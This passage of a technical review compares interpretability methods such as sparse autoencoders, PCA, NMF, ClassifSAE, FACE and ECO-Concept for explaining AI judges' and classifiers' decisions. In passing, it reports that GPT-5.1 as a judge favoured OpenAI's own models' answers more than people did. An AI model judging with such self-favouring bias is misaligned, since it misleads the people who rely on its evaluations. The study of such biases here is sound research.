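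However, the supervised AUCs are not implausibly high. The other judges agree with GPT-5.1 on 82% of pairs, so its verdicts are at least that predictable from the texts, and an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to only about 73% correct under the assumptions used earlier. The network also switched off half of its hidden units at random during training, a standard precaution against memorising. I think most of the lead is probably real, but rerunning the study with one fixed split and the missing baselines would settle the matter with little effort.

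### What the readable features revealed

Wedgwood and colleagues studied the judges using only the differential SAE's features, not the supervised methods. For each of the 18 readable features, they estimated how much more often an answer wins when it has that property, holding length constant, and compared the estimates for judges with those for people.

Some results confirmed known tendencies. Claude favoured answers that fulfil potentially sensitive requests about four percentage points less than people did. On a similar feature about harmful or inappropriate requests, Claude and GPT-5.1 both scored about six points lower than people. Other results were new. All three judges favoured answers built around concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to favour the flexible answers.

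The features also offered a partial explanation of GPT-5.1's bias toward OpenAI's own models, whose answers it preferred 12 percentage points more often than people did. The feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't. That is about twice the rate expected of a typical feature, since four of the 32 features are active per pair and an average feature is therefore active on an eighth of pairs. Differences over refusal might account for some of GPT-5.1's apparent preference for OpenAI's models, but most of the cases would still need another explanation.

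Wedgwood and colleagues repeated the analysis for GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. Reddit users favoured legal answers that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. GPT-5.1 was also about 16 points more favourable than users to answers that focus on clarifying facts or formal processes instead of suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment. On academic questions, many features tracked length and formality, both of which GPT-5.1 favoured more than users did. The legal biases would have been hard to guess in advance, and a higher AUC would not have revealed them without descriptions of the features.

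### The same kind of SAE on people's choices

Movva and colleagues studied seven datasets of human preferences, so their results don't explain any model's decisions. Unlike Wedgwood and colleagues, though, they report the score of the whole embedding and include a separate ceiling model. For the ceiling, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, as a reward model on each dataset's choices. A larger version with 8 billion parameters did no better on their largest dataset (68.7% accuracy against 68.6%), so the ceiling doesn't seem to be low merely because the model was small.

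They give AUCs for five of the datasets. In LMArena, users vote between two chatbots' answers. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values. HH-RLHF was an early collection for training assistants to be helpful and harmless, and the Reddit data use votes on comments. The last column below shows the SAE's gain over chance as a share of the reward model's gain over chance.

| Dataset | 32 SAE features | Whole embedding | Reward model | SAE's share |
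|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares. By the same calculation, the SAE features achieve 84% of the whole embedding's gain. The shares behind both averages vary a lot. On LMArena, 32 features predict people's votes almost as well as a fine-tuned language model does, but on HH-RLHF they capture less than a third of what is predictable.

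The gap between the SAE and the reward model averages 0.094. About two thirds of it (0.063) remains when a linear classifier uses the whole embedding, so only a third comes from reducing the embedding to 32 features. A better extraction method could close at most that third if it still feeds linear features of the same embeddings to a linear classifier. Closing the rest would require a different encoder, a nonlinear predictor or the prompt as an added input. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt with the answers raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed a fifth of its gap to the reward model.

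A feature extracted from the answers alone can record that an answer brings up a topic, but not whether the topic was relevant to the prompt. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than answers that didn't. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the annotators were apparently rejecting digressions.

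SAE features predicted judges' verdicts less well than people's choices, which is odd because judges are presumably more consistent than a crowd of annotators. On the three collections Wedgwood and colleagues used, their own SAE reached only 0.61 to 0.66 on judges' verdicts, while the SAE features in the table above reach 0.67 to 0.70 on people's choices. Differences in setup may explain this. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE and regression for each dataset, and for PRISM they used only the best and worst answers to each prompt, which are easier to tell apart. Judges may also weigh the answers against the prompt more than people do. Fitting the same features to people's choices and judges' verdicts on identical pairs would separate these explanations.

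### How well the count of readable features replicates

Movva and colleagues also compared their SAE with PCA and with the 32 raw coordinates that vary most. They described and checked every feature in the same way, and averaged the results over all seven datasets:

| Features | Average fidelity | Readable | Readable and distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
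| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The counts for the SAE and PCA are close to Wedgwood and colleagues' 18 and 4, even though one study checked descriptions on 300 random active pairs and the other on 100 strongly activating ones. This agreement makes the SAE's readability advantage over PCA the best-supported result in this group of studies. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because they share an encoder, an SAE design, three sources of text and a family of language models that writes and checks the descriptions.

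The result for raw coordinates is surprising, because single coordinates aren't supposed to mean anything. This is partly because a description tested on 300 pairs can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, and the coordinates' average is barely above that. But the low threshold doesn't explain why raw coordinates beat PCA. Sparse activations, which give the SAE an advantage, don't explain it either, since raw coordinates and PCA features are both active on practically every pair. PCA seems to be an unusually weak baseline for readability. An SAE that beats PCA by a factor of four beats the raw coordinates by a factor of only about one and a half.

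The fixed budget of 32 features also affects the comparison. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, predictions did not improve, and the share of features that were both readable and distinct fell from 39.3% to 29.2%. (The 39.3% doesn't match the 18 out of 32, or 56%, in the table, so the two analyses probably used different criteria.) The number of useful features still rose, from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment. Someone who wants accurate predictions from a short list has little reason to go beyond 32 features, but an auditor looking for unsuspected biases might be willing to read 128 descriptions to find 72 distinct concepts.

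Replacing the encoder seems to matter less. Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure on HH-RLHF with an open encoder based on ModernBERT and matched each feature to the one with the most similar description from the original run. The pairs they show are close, such as two features for refusing to help with harmful or unethical behaviour. However, this matching always returns a nearest neighbour, and they don't report how similar the matches would be for unrelated features.

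### Checks on whether the features are useful

As described earlier, Movva and colleagues compared their features with annotators' written reasons and had outside researchers rate them. The match rate with the reasons was 60.4%, against 33.3% for random inactive features, but it varied widely between features. The most frequently matched feature fitted 866 of the 5,000 reasons, and the least frequently matched fitted 32. For the ratings, they took the ten strongest predictors from each of five datasets and dropped three that predicted nothing once the others were in the regression. The raters therefore saw only the strongest predictors, so their approval is weak evidence about the typical feature.

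A more practical test used the features to repair training data. The strongest predictor on LMArena was refusal, which reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was most active, one answer usually refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the largest activations and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Its scores on other subjects stayed within the margin of error. The feature had evidently identified the pairs that led the model to prefer unsafe answers. This test needed both scores to be good enough, since the researchers used the description to choose the feature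 and the activations to choose which pairs to change.

### Comparing SAE features with hypotheses from language models

Instead of using an SAE or PCA, a researcher could skip embeddings and ask a language model what distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al.) works this way.

Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets. For each method, they regressed people's choices on its ten features, controlling for length, and counted the features with a significant weight. A feature that repeats another will usually fail this test. The SAE produced 43 significant features out of 50, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' features into one regression, 34 of the SAE's and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's were significant, so each method had found preferences that the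 other missed. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, each method had eight significant features on its own, but in the joint regression all eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's features stayed significant and only four of the SAE's did.

The two methods also differ in what they find. Inverse Constitutional AI produced general principles, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. It missed LMArena users' preferences for unsafe answers and formatted text, which were among the largest effects in the data.

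The comparison may favour the SAE in one respect. Inverse Constitutional AI's feature values come from a language model that reads each principle and marks which answer fits it better, so its score depends on how the principles are worded. The SAE's feature values appear to be its activations, so a feature could be significant because of something its description leaves out, such as the curtness that accompanies refusals. In a fair test, a language model would also label the pairs using the SAE's descriptions. This would have been feasible, since Movva and colleagues labelled pairs this way to compare how different datasets treat the same property.

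### Testing the words instead of the activations

Movva and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with HypotheSAEs, which selects SAE features with the lasso and treats each feature's description as a hypothesis. They prove a bound on how much predictive power can be lost when a description replaces its feature.

Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text has the described property. The outcome $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. The predictiveness of the feature is the difference in average outcome between the texts where it is active and the rest:

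$$S(Z)=\big|\,\mathbb E[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[Y\mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

and $S(\hat Z)$ is the same quantity for the description. With precision and recall defined as before, the result is

$$S(\hat Z)\;\ge\;S(Z)-\delta,\qquad \delta=\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

If the lower of precision and recall is 85%, at most 15% of the texts in either group, the active texts or the texts with the property, fall outside the overlap. Since $Y$ differs by at most 1 between any two texts, the average outcomes of the two groups can differ by at most 0.15. The denominator accounts for the change in the comparison group and is close to 1 when the property is rare.

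Suppose a refusal feature is active on 10% of answers, and the judge rejects 80% of those and 45% of the others, so $S(Z)=0.35$. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 85%, $\delta$ is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, and the description's predictiveness is at least 0.18. But if precision falls to 60%, the property is present on about 14% of answers, $\delta$ is 0.4/0.86, or about 0.47, and the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. An accurate description of a predictive feature is certain to be predictive, but many descriptions that pass a significance test are far too inaccurate for the bound to be useful, so they have to be tested directly.

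In its main evaluation, HypotheSAEs generated hypotheses on three real tasks about what predicts a headline's clicks, a congressional speaker's party and a restaurant review's rating. For example, one hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock attract more clicks, and another was that headlines asking the reader a question attract fewer. Of 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant predictors, compared with 24 for the best of three baseline methods. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew which hypotheses were correct, HypotheSAEs beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1.

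It was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely mainly on language models, and cost about as much as BERTopic, a standard topic model. Movva and colleagues attribute the larger number of findings to learning features without the outcome and selecting them afterwards, which lets the method consider a wider range of hypotheses. If they are right, the supervised methods' shortage of readable features isn't specific to Wedgwood and colleagues' network.

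*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) introduces ExperiGen, in which language model agents propose and test hypotheses. On tasks that include fake hotel reviews, persuasive writing and headlines, ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size. As the datasets got larger, the computation it needed grew at a similar rate to that of HypotheSAEs, and much more slowly than that of HypoGeniC, an earlier language model method. The SAE's advantage in 2025 therefore came partly from being compared with methods that made weak use of language models. Nobody seems to have run ExperiGen on the verdicts of AI judges, where its hypotheses could be compared with the differential SAE's 18 features.

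### A language model as the encoder

The SAEs discussed so far all worked on one embedding per text. Jiang and colleagues' data-analysis toolkit, from December 2025, instead runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B, applies an SAE with 65,536 features to every token, and keeps each feature's largest activation across the text. Because the SAE already exists and comes with feature descriptions, an analyst can use it on a new collection of texts without training anything.

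The toolkit doesn't predict decisions, so it has no AUC to compare with the others. Its closest task is finding how one model's answers differ from those of other models. It compares how often each feature is active in the two sets of answers, and a language model turns the features with the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses. Another language model then checks each hypothesis on every answer. The final score is the difference between the two sets in how often the hypothesized property occurs, so it evaluates the hypothesis as written rather than the feature activations.

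On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than the hypotheses from two methods that relied on language models alone, and those methods used two to eight times as many tokens. In the analysis of Grok 4, the model clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than the other nine models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The two language-model methods tended to propose broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. Movva and colleagues saw the same contrast between specific and general findings with Inverse Constitutional AI.

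SAE features were also more reliable than a language model for finding rare patterns. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten combined unrelated properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The SAE features revealed these combinations, while a language model that read the texts sometimes missed them, depending on the order of the texts.

A search experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that ordinary text embeddings may capture subject matter better than style. When they searched for texts in which a model is stuck in a repetitive loop, OpenAI's larger text encoder returned a text that discussed loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated the same French phrase over and over. Across six collections, the SAE features matched or beat the text embeddings on searches for properties like tone and reasoning style. If the smaller encoder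 in the judge studies has the same bias towards subject matter, the features in those studies may under-represent style, and some of the unpredicted verdicts may depend on style.

This result also complicates Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, because searching for a named property is a way of acting on a known concept. But the search compared the SAE only with general-purpose embeddings, and a classifier trained for each property might well have outperformed all of them.

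The toolkit's features depend on the chat data used to train its SAE, and it worked best on texts similar to that data. It had descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, which Jiang and colleagues suggest is because Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, had removed many features related to harmful content. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, some of the clearest differences between judges and people involved refusals of harmful requests. A small SAE trained on the answer pairs found these biases, but an auditor who relied on Goodfire's SAE could miss them.

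## Comparisons on a model's own internal representations

Comparisons that take features from inside the deciding model have mostly used text and image classifiers rather than AI judges, because such comparisons require open weights and decisions that are easy to count.

### ClassifSAE and four rivals on seven language models

Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods on four tasks: sorting news articles into four topics (AG News), telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB), and detecting offensive language and sentiment in tweets. They fine-tuned five language models for each task, from BERT with 110 million parameters to GPT-J with 6 billion. For the two largest models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they left the weights unchanged and learned a prompt embedding for each task. They recorded one vector per text near the end of the network and used each method to extract 20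 features from these vectors.

ICA and the ordinary TopK SAE learn their features without using the model's decisions, although the researchers then used a logistic regression to choose which SAE features to keep. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues published with their completeness score, looks for directions from which a small network can rebuild a representation that preserves the model's decision. It also pulls each direction towards a group of similar texts and keeps the directions apart. HI-Concept, from 2024, builds on ConceptSHAP. During training, it removes random groups of features and rewards any change this causes in the model's output.

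ClassifSAE, the researchers' own method, adds two components to a TopK SAE. The first is a linear classifier, trained jointly with the SAE, that has to reproduce the language model's decisions from a small subset of the SAE's features (for Pythia 1B, the SAE has 4,096 in total). This training concentrates the information relevant to the decision in that subset, while the other features help reconstruct the representation. For the evaluation, the researchers keep the subset and set all other features to zero.

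The second addition is a penalty on features that are active on too many texts. Without it, some SAE features were active on a very large share of the texts and were closely correlated with one another. With a limit of 10% and 500 texts in a training batch, a feature can be active on 50 texts without penalty. If it is active on 70, training adds its 20 weakest activations to the loss.

Le Bail and colleagues scored a feature's readability by how similar the texts that activate it are. They split each feature's activations into a high and a low group, embedded the texts in the high group with a small separate encoder, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The table gives this average in standard deviations above the average similarity between pairs in the dataset, so a feature scores zero if its texts are no more alike than random ones. The flip rate covers only texts where the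 ablated feature is active. All figures are averages over the seven models and four datasets.

| Method | Decisions recovered | Flip rate | Text similarity | Texts where active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 99% | 21% | 0.12 | 51% |
| ClassifSAE | 97% | 13% | 0.41 | 9% |
| TopK SAE | 95% | 7% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ConceptSHAP | 95% | 3% | 0.28 | 32% |
| ICA | 98% | 3% | 0.02 | 100% |

HI-Concept's features had the strongest effect on decisions but were active on quite dissimilar texts. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't yet reconcile causal effect with interpretability. The clearest evidence is that moving from ConceptSHAP to HI-Concept raised the flip rate about sixfold and cut text similarity by more than half. Even this comparison isn't a clean test, because HI-Concept also had a lower activation threshold, which makes its features active on more texts and tends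 to make those texts less similar.

Each method's training also favored the test on which it did best. HI-Concept's training rewards large ablation effects. ClassifSAE's cap limits each feature to few texts, which favors text similarity because a feature active on half of all news articles has to cover at least two of the four equally common topics. In experiments on Pythia 1B that switched the two additions on and off, the joint classifier raised the ablation effect, and the cap alone gave the highest text similarity. The trade-off in the table therefore partly reflects the training objectives, and other objectives might give a better compromise.

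Some individual results show why flip rates need careful interpretation. When HI-Concept ran on DeBERTa's representations of news articles, about five of the 20 features were active on a typical article, and removing a single one flipped the decision 81% of the time. Five separate properties are unlikely to each be that decisive, so it is more likely that the decoder, a nonlinear network, produces an unusable reconstruction whenever a feature is missing. ConceptSHAP had the opposite problem on film reviews. With three of the models, its features recovered more than 99% of decisions, yet the flip rate was 0.00%, presumably because the remaining features always made up for the missing one. Duplicate features seem to have hurt the ordinary SAE's results too. On Pythia 1B, removing only some of the features tied to a news topic had less effect with the ordinary SAE than with ClassifSAE, but removing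 all of them had about the same effect with both.

As in the earlier example of ICA and ClassifSAE on Llama, counting flips over all texts changes the order, and ClassifSAE drops from second place to fourth. Multiplying each method's flip rate by how often its features are active gives roughly 10% for HI-Concept, 3% for ICA, 2.5% for the ordinary SAE and just over 1% for ClassifSAE and ConceptSHAP.

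The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. On Llama, ClassifSAE had the highest flip rate (17.6%, against 16.0% for the ordinary SAE and 7.3% for HI-Concept), and ConceptSHAP narrowly had the highest text similarity. The ordinary SAE's flip rate was high largely because of the tweet sentiment task, where its features flipped 29% of decisions but recovered only 70.5%, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. Llama's results might differ from those of the smaller models because of its size or because it used a learned prompt instead of fine-tuning, but HI-Concept still came first on Mistral, which also used a learned prompt. The difference could also be due to chance, since each method ran only once per model and dataset.

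The ranking also depends on the dataset. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had the highest text similarity for every model and dataset, but their detailed results show this for only 22 of the 28 combinations. It scored highest on news articles with every model. On film reviews, it came third with three models and led by tiny margins with the rest. We would expect this if the separate encoder mostly registers subject matter. A feature that helps sort news by topic will collect similar articles. A feature for enthusiastic praise will collect reviews of every kind of film, so its score will be low even if the feature is readable.

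In one example from the study, such features helped explain why Pythia 1B classified a report on Lithuania's basketball team beating the United States as world news instead of sport. Two sport features were active, but so was a strong feature for world events, and the words contributing most to it were "(AFP) AFP", the news agency's tag. The tag is probably common in world news, so the model had apparently learned to associate it with that topic. HI-Concept's features for the same article gave no comparable clue.

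ClassifSAE also trained faster than HI-Concept on Llama, taking 14 minutes compared with 84. This is because ClassifSAE needs only the model's recorded decisions, while HI-Concept has to run the last part of the model repeatedly during training.

### From matrix factorisation to FACE

For image classifiers, much of the work builds on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared it with PCA and k-means on three networks and ten ImageNet classes. On ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When the researchers repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, the instability of the directions was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. They chose NMF as the best compromise, since its error was close to PCA's and its directions were much more stable. They didn't measure readability in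 this comparison, but relied on earlier studies with people, including their own work on CRAFT, which applies NMF to small crops of images.

Fel and colleagues also found that both the extraction scores and the estimates of each feature's importance tended to improve towards the end of the network. The improvement in importance estimates has a mathematical explanation. Only a linear step follows the penultimate layer, so the effect of removing several features there is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Removing features in order of their contributions, largest first, therefore lowers the output as fast as possible. Fel and colleagues prove that four common ways of estimating importance give this order at the penultimate layer, but the guarantee doesn't hold at earlier layers.

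NMF fits the representation without regard to how the classifier uses it. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, added a penalty for changing the model's predictions. With $Z$ for the representations and $UV^\top$ for their reconstruction, FACE minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert Z-UV^\top\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

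where $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities that the model gives for the original and the rebuilt representation. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a picture shows a rabbit and 10% that it shows a hare, and rebuilding changes this to 60% and 40%. The predicted class stays the same, but the penalty term is $0.9\ln 1.5+0.1\ln 0.25\approx 0.23$.

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on two image networks, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with ten ImageNet classes, five from COCO and four hair and hat attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Its rivals were CRAFT and ICE, which both use NMF, and, in a smaller test, the clustering method ACE. They extracted 25 features per class from images that the network had classified correctly. The deletion score is the average loss of accuracy as they remove features, the most important first. The insertion score is the average accuracy as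 they add features to an empty representation in the same order. Higher is better for both. These are the results for ResNet-34:

| Method | ImageNet: deletion / insertion | COCO: deletion / insertion | CelebA: deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.97 |
| CRAFT | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 0.95 |
| ICE | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
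| ACE | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.50 | – |

The ImageNet deletion scores are the same as if accuracy had dropped from 100% to zero all at once after about two deletions for FACE, five for CRAFT and twelve for ICE. FACE also did best on both scores with MobileNetV2.

It is doubtful, however, that the penalty produced these gains. Bhusal and colleagues recommend $\lambda=10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO. In their ImageNet sweep, the average KL divergence was 0.302 at every tested value from $10^{-25}$, which is effectively no penalty, to $10^{-5}$, and it was higher at 0.1 and above. The starting point of the optimisation mattered a great deal for golf, the one class they tested, where a structured starting point gave a deletion score of 0.92 and a random one gave 0.39. They recommend a strong penalty ($\lambda=10^5$) only for CelebA, where FACE's lead over CRAFT in deletion was smallest. They attribute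 the small lead to CelebA having only four classes, which may be right. Running CRAFT from FACE's starting point would show how much the penalty adds.

FACE's features may also be less informative than its scores suggest. Bhusal and colleagues use the Gini index to measure how concentrated importance is in a few features, and treat more concentrated explanations as simpler. With 25 features, the index can't exceed 0.96, and FACE reached 0.947 with ResNet-34 on COCO. If $s$ is the top feature's share of the total importance, the index is at most $(22+2s)/25$, so $s$ must average at least 84%. A single feature that nearly determines whether the network predicts "train" will do very well on deletion and insertion. But it could be little more than the network's "train" score, like the feature described earlier whose best description was "answers this judge prefers".

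Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether people can understand FACE's features. They show example images instead of measuring this. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top feature highlights hair and FACE's highlights the face, and they conclude that the network relies on the face rather than the hair. That conclusion assumes that FACE correctly identifies what the network uses. One could test this by editing the hair and the face separately and seeing which edit changes the prediction.

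### Training features to be readable

ClassifSAE and FACE use the model's decisions to shape the features, while Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a readability test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. Their method, ECO-Concept, trains a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one. The classifier is built on the language model RoBERTa, and its prediction is a weighted sum of 20 concept features. The features compete for each word of the text, and a feature's activation is the total attention it gets over all the words.

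After an initial round of training, the readability feedback works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature, with the activation of each word, and either summarises what the marked words share or replies that it sees no relation.
2. GPT-4o-mini gets the summary and marks the matching words in further texts, 100 per feature.
3. Training penalises the difference between these marks and the feature's attention, more heavily for features that matter more to the prediction. If GPT-4o saw no relation, training pushes the feature's attention towards zero.
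4. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with three methods on seven datasets, including AG News and IMDB. Two of them, Cockatiel and ConceptSHAP, ran on a trained classifier, and Cockatiel applies NMF to its last layer. The third, ProtoTEx, is a classifier with explanations built in, like ECO-Concept, and bases its predictions on how closely a text matches learned prototypes. People took an intruder test with four highlighted examples per question, so guessing would give 25%. The first column below gives their average accuracy over the seven datasets, and the last gives the average share of features for which a language model found a clear meaning.

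| Method | Intruder accuracy, all datasets | AG News | IMDB | Features with a clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 81% | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| Cockatiel | 73% | 77% | 83% | 50% |
| ConceptSHAP | 59% | 68% | 63% | 46% |
| ProtoTEx | 57% | 75% | 68% | 37% |

ECO-Concept has an advantage when the language model judges the features, because it was trained using nearly the same test. The intruder results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the feedback produced more readable features. ECO-Concept came first on all seven datasets, though on the Twitter data it beat Cockatiel and ConceptSHAP by only one answer in 60. People and the language model disagreed about some features. On IMDB, the language model found a clear meaning in only 35% of Cockatiel's features, but people identified 83% of the intruders.

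Making its concepts readable reduced ECO-Concept's accuracy only slightly. It was about as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier (94.1% for both on AG News, 93.7% for both on IMDB) and slightly more accurate than ProtoTEx (91.5% and 93.5%). Cockatiel and ConceptSHAP have no accuracy of their own to compare, because they explain a classifier without replacing it. The study also gives results for what appears to be the same model before the readability feedback. The feedback raised the average share of features with a clear meaning from 62% to 68% and lowered average accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Nearly a third of the features the classifier used for its predictions still had no clear meaning afterwards.

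Sun and colleagues also asked people to predict the classifier's output on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. People were right 98% of the time on beer and 87% on news with ECO-Concept's explanations, compared with 97% and 83% with Cockatiel's, and 81% and 71% with no explanation. Each method had 60 answers per dataset, so ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is one answer on beer and two on news. These scores are hard to compare with ConSim's because participants saw an explanation of the same text whose label they had to predict, including how much each concept counted towards each class. They could often have used this information to get the answer without understanding the concepts.

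### Which rankings recur

NMF does consistently well with readers. It ranked first in ConSim, where the readers were language models. Cockatiel, which uses NMF, came second to ECO-Concept on average in the intruder tests, and second on both datasets where people predicted outputs. PCA repeatedly produces concepts that are hard to read, both with separate encoders and with internal representations.

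ICA's rank depends on the measure. It tied with SAEs for second place in ConSim, but in Le Bail and colleagues' study, the texts that activated its features were hardly more alike than random ones. ConSim's explanations used only the few words that activate a feature most strongly, while the text similarity score in Le Bail and colleagues' study covers every text in the high-activation group, which can be a large part of the dataset. ICA features may well be readable only where they activate most strongly.

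Whether CRAFT or ICE scores better depends on the measure, even within one study. CRAFT had the better deletion score on both networks and all three datasets. ICE had the better insertion score in half of these cases, including ImageNet with MobileNetV2 (0.92 against 0.89). Duplicate features may explain this, since they hide the effect of deleting a feature but not of inserting one.

Studies also differ on whether reconstruction error ranks methods in the same order as output fidelity. Kůr and colleagues found nearly the same order on ResNet-50. In Bhusal and colleagues' results, ICE always had the lowest reconstruction error, but on ImageNet it changed the predicted probabilities the most. This may be because Kůr and colleagues measured changes in the raw outputs, while Bhusal and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures changes in probabilities, and these can shift sharply when two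 classes are close.

Methods that use the model's outputs during training often have larger ablation effects, but not always. ConceptSHAP uses the model's decisions in training, yet its flip rate was about the same as ICA's. Its training objective only rewards the whole set of features for preserving decisions, which doesn't push any single feature to be indispensable.

The choice of layer explains few of these differences, because nearly all the comparisons took place at or near the last layer. The rankings may therefore not hold at earlier layers. Le Bail and colleagues tested ClassifSAE at every layer of two models and found that it recovered fewer decisions towards the early layers, but they didn't vary the layer for the methods they compared it with. The number of features doesn't explain much either, since the methods mostly had 20 or 25. But the best number depends on the measure.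 FACE's deletion and insertion scores rose steeply up to about 25 features and then levelled off, while ECO-Concept's share of features with a clear meaning fell beyond 20.

A more serious problem is that ClassifSAE, FACE and ECO-Concept each did best, at least on readability or ablation, in a study by their own inventors, who also chose the rivals' settings. Bhusal and colleagues picked the best $\lambda$ for FACE on each dataset, while CRAFT has no such setting. Sun and colleagues searched for the best weights for ECO-Concept's training terms but describe no similar search for its rivals. Le Bail and colleagues did adjust ConceptSHAP's activation threshold for each model and dataset, but they kept the weights of its other training terms fixed and used the settings recommended by HI-Concept's inventors throughout. None of the three new methods has been compared with either of the others,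 although ClassifSAE and ECO-Concept both used 20 features on AG News and IMDB. Running intruder tests on ClassifSAE's features for those two datasets would be an easy way to start comparing them.

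## Why interpretability and predictive power come apart

In Wedgwood and colleagues' table, the methods with the highest AUC had few readable features or none, even though a method that finds the properties a judge responds to should produce features that are both easy to describe and good at predicting verdicts. One reason is mathematical and applies whenever researchers fit a linear classifier to the features. Other reasons come from how a method learns its features and from what the activations contain besides the described concept.

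### Mixing the features leaves the predictions unchanged

Let the row vector $a$ hold an input's $m$ activations, and let $R$ be any invertible $m\times m$ matrix. The entries of $aR$ are $m$ new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones. An unpenalised linear classifier predicts equally well from either set, just as it does from rotated embeddings, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any weights $w$ and constant $b$, we have $aw+b=(aR)(R^{-1}w)+b$, so every classifier on the old features has a counterpart on the new ones with identical predictions.
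2. Because $R$ is invertible, the converse also holds, so the best fit on one set makes the same predictions as the best fit on the other.

Suppose logistic regression finds that a judge's log-odds of preferring answer A are $-2r+0.5\ell$, where $r$ measures refusal and $\ell$ measures length. If we replace these features with $r+\ell$ and $r-\ell$, which nobody has a word for, weights of −0.75 and −1.25 give the same log-odds on every pair of answers. The AUC stays the same, but the number of readable features may fall from two to zero.

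PCA and ICA are the standard example. ICA usually starts from the first $m$ principal components, then rescales and rotates them, so its features are an invertible mixture of the PCA features. With 32 features each, the two methods must therefore get the same AUC, even if only the ICA features are readable. The same applies to supervised PCA in the judge study, which only rotates the network's concept layer. Its AUC of 0.81 for GPT-5.1 measures how well the network predicts, and any invertible mixture of the layer would have scored the same.

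The equality doesn't hold when two methods keep different subspaces, or when one of them isn't linear. A TopK SAE sets most activations to zero, and no linear mixture of PCA features can reproduce that. Some penalties on the weights also break the equality, such as the lasso, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights. A penalty on the sum of squared weights doesn't, because it treats all rotations alike. If the log-odds were $-2r$, the refusal feature alone would be enough, but both mixed features would be needed, each with a weight of −1. A model limited to one feature would therefore predict better with the readable refusal feature than with either mixed one.

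When the number of features is tightly limited, prediction depends on which axes a method chooses. The limit favours axes that match the judge's decisions, but these aren't necessarily readable. If only one feature were allowed, the most predictive would be the classifier score, and its best description would be "answers this judge prefers".

### Training on the decisions favours mixtures

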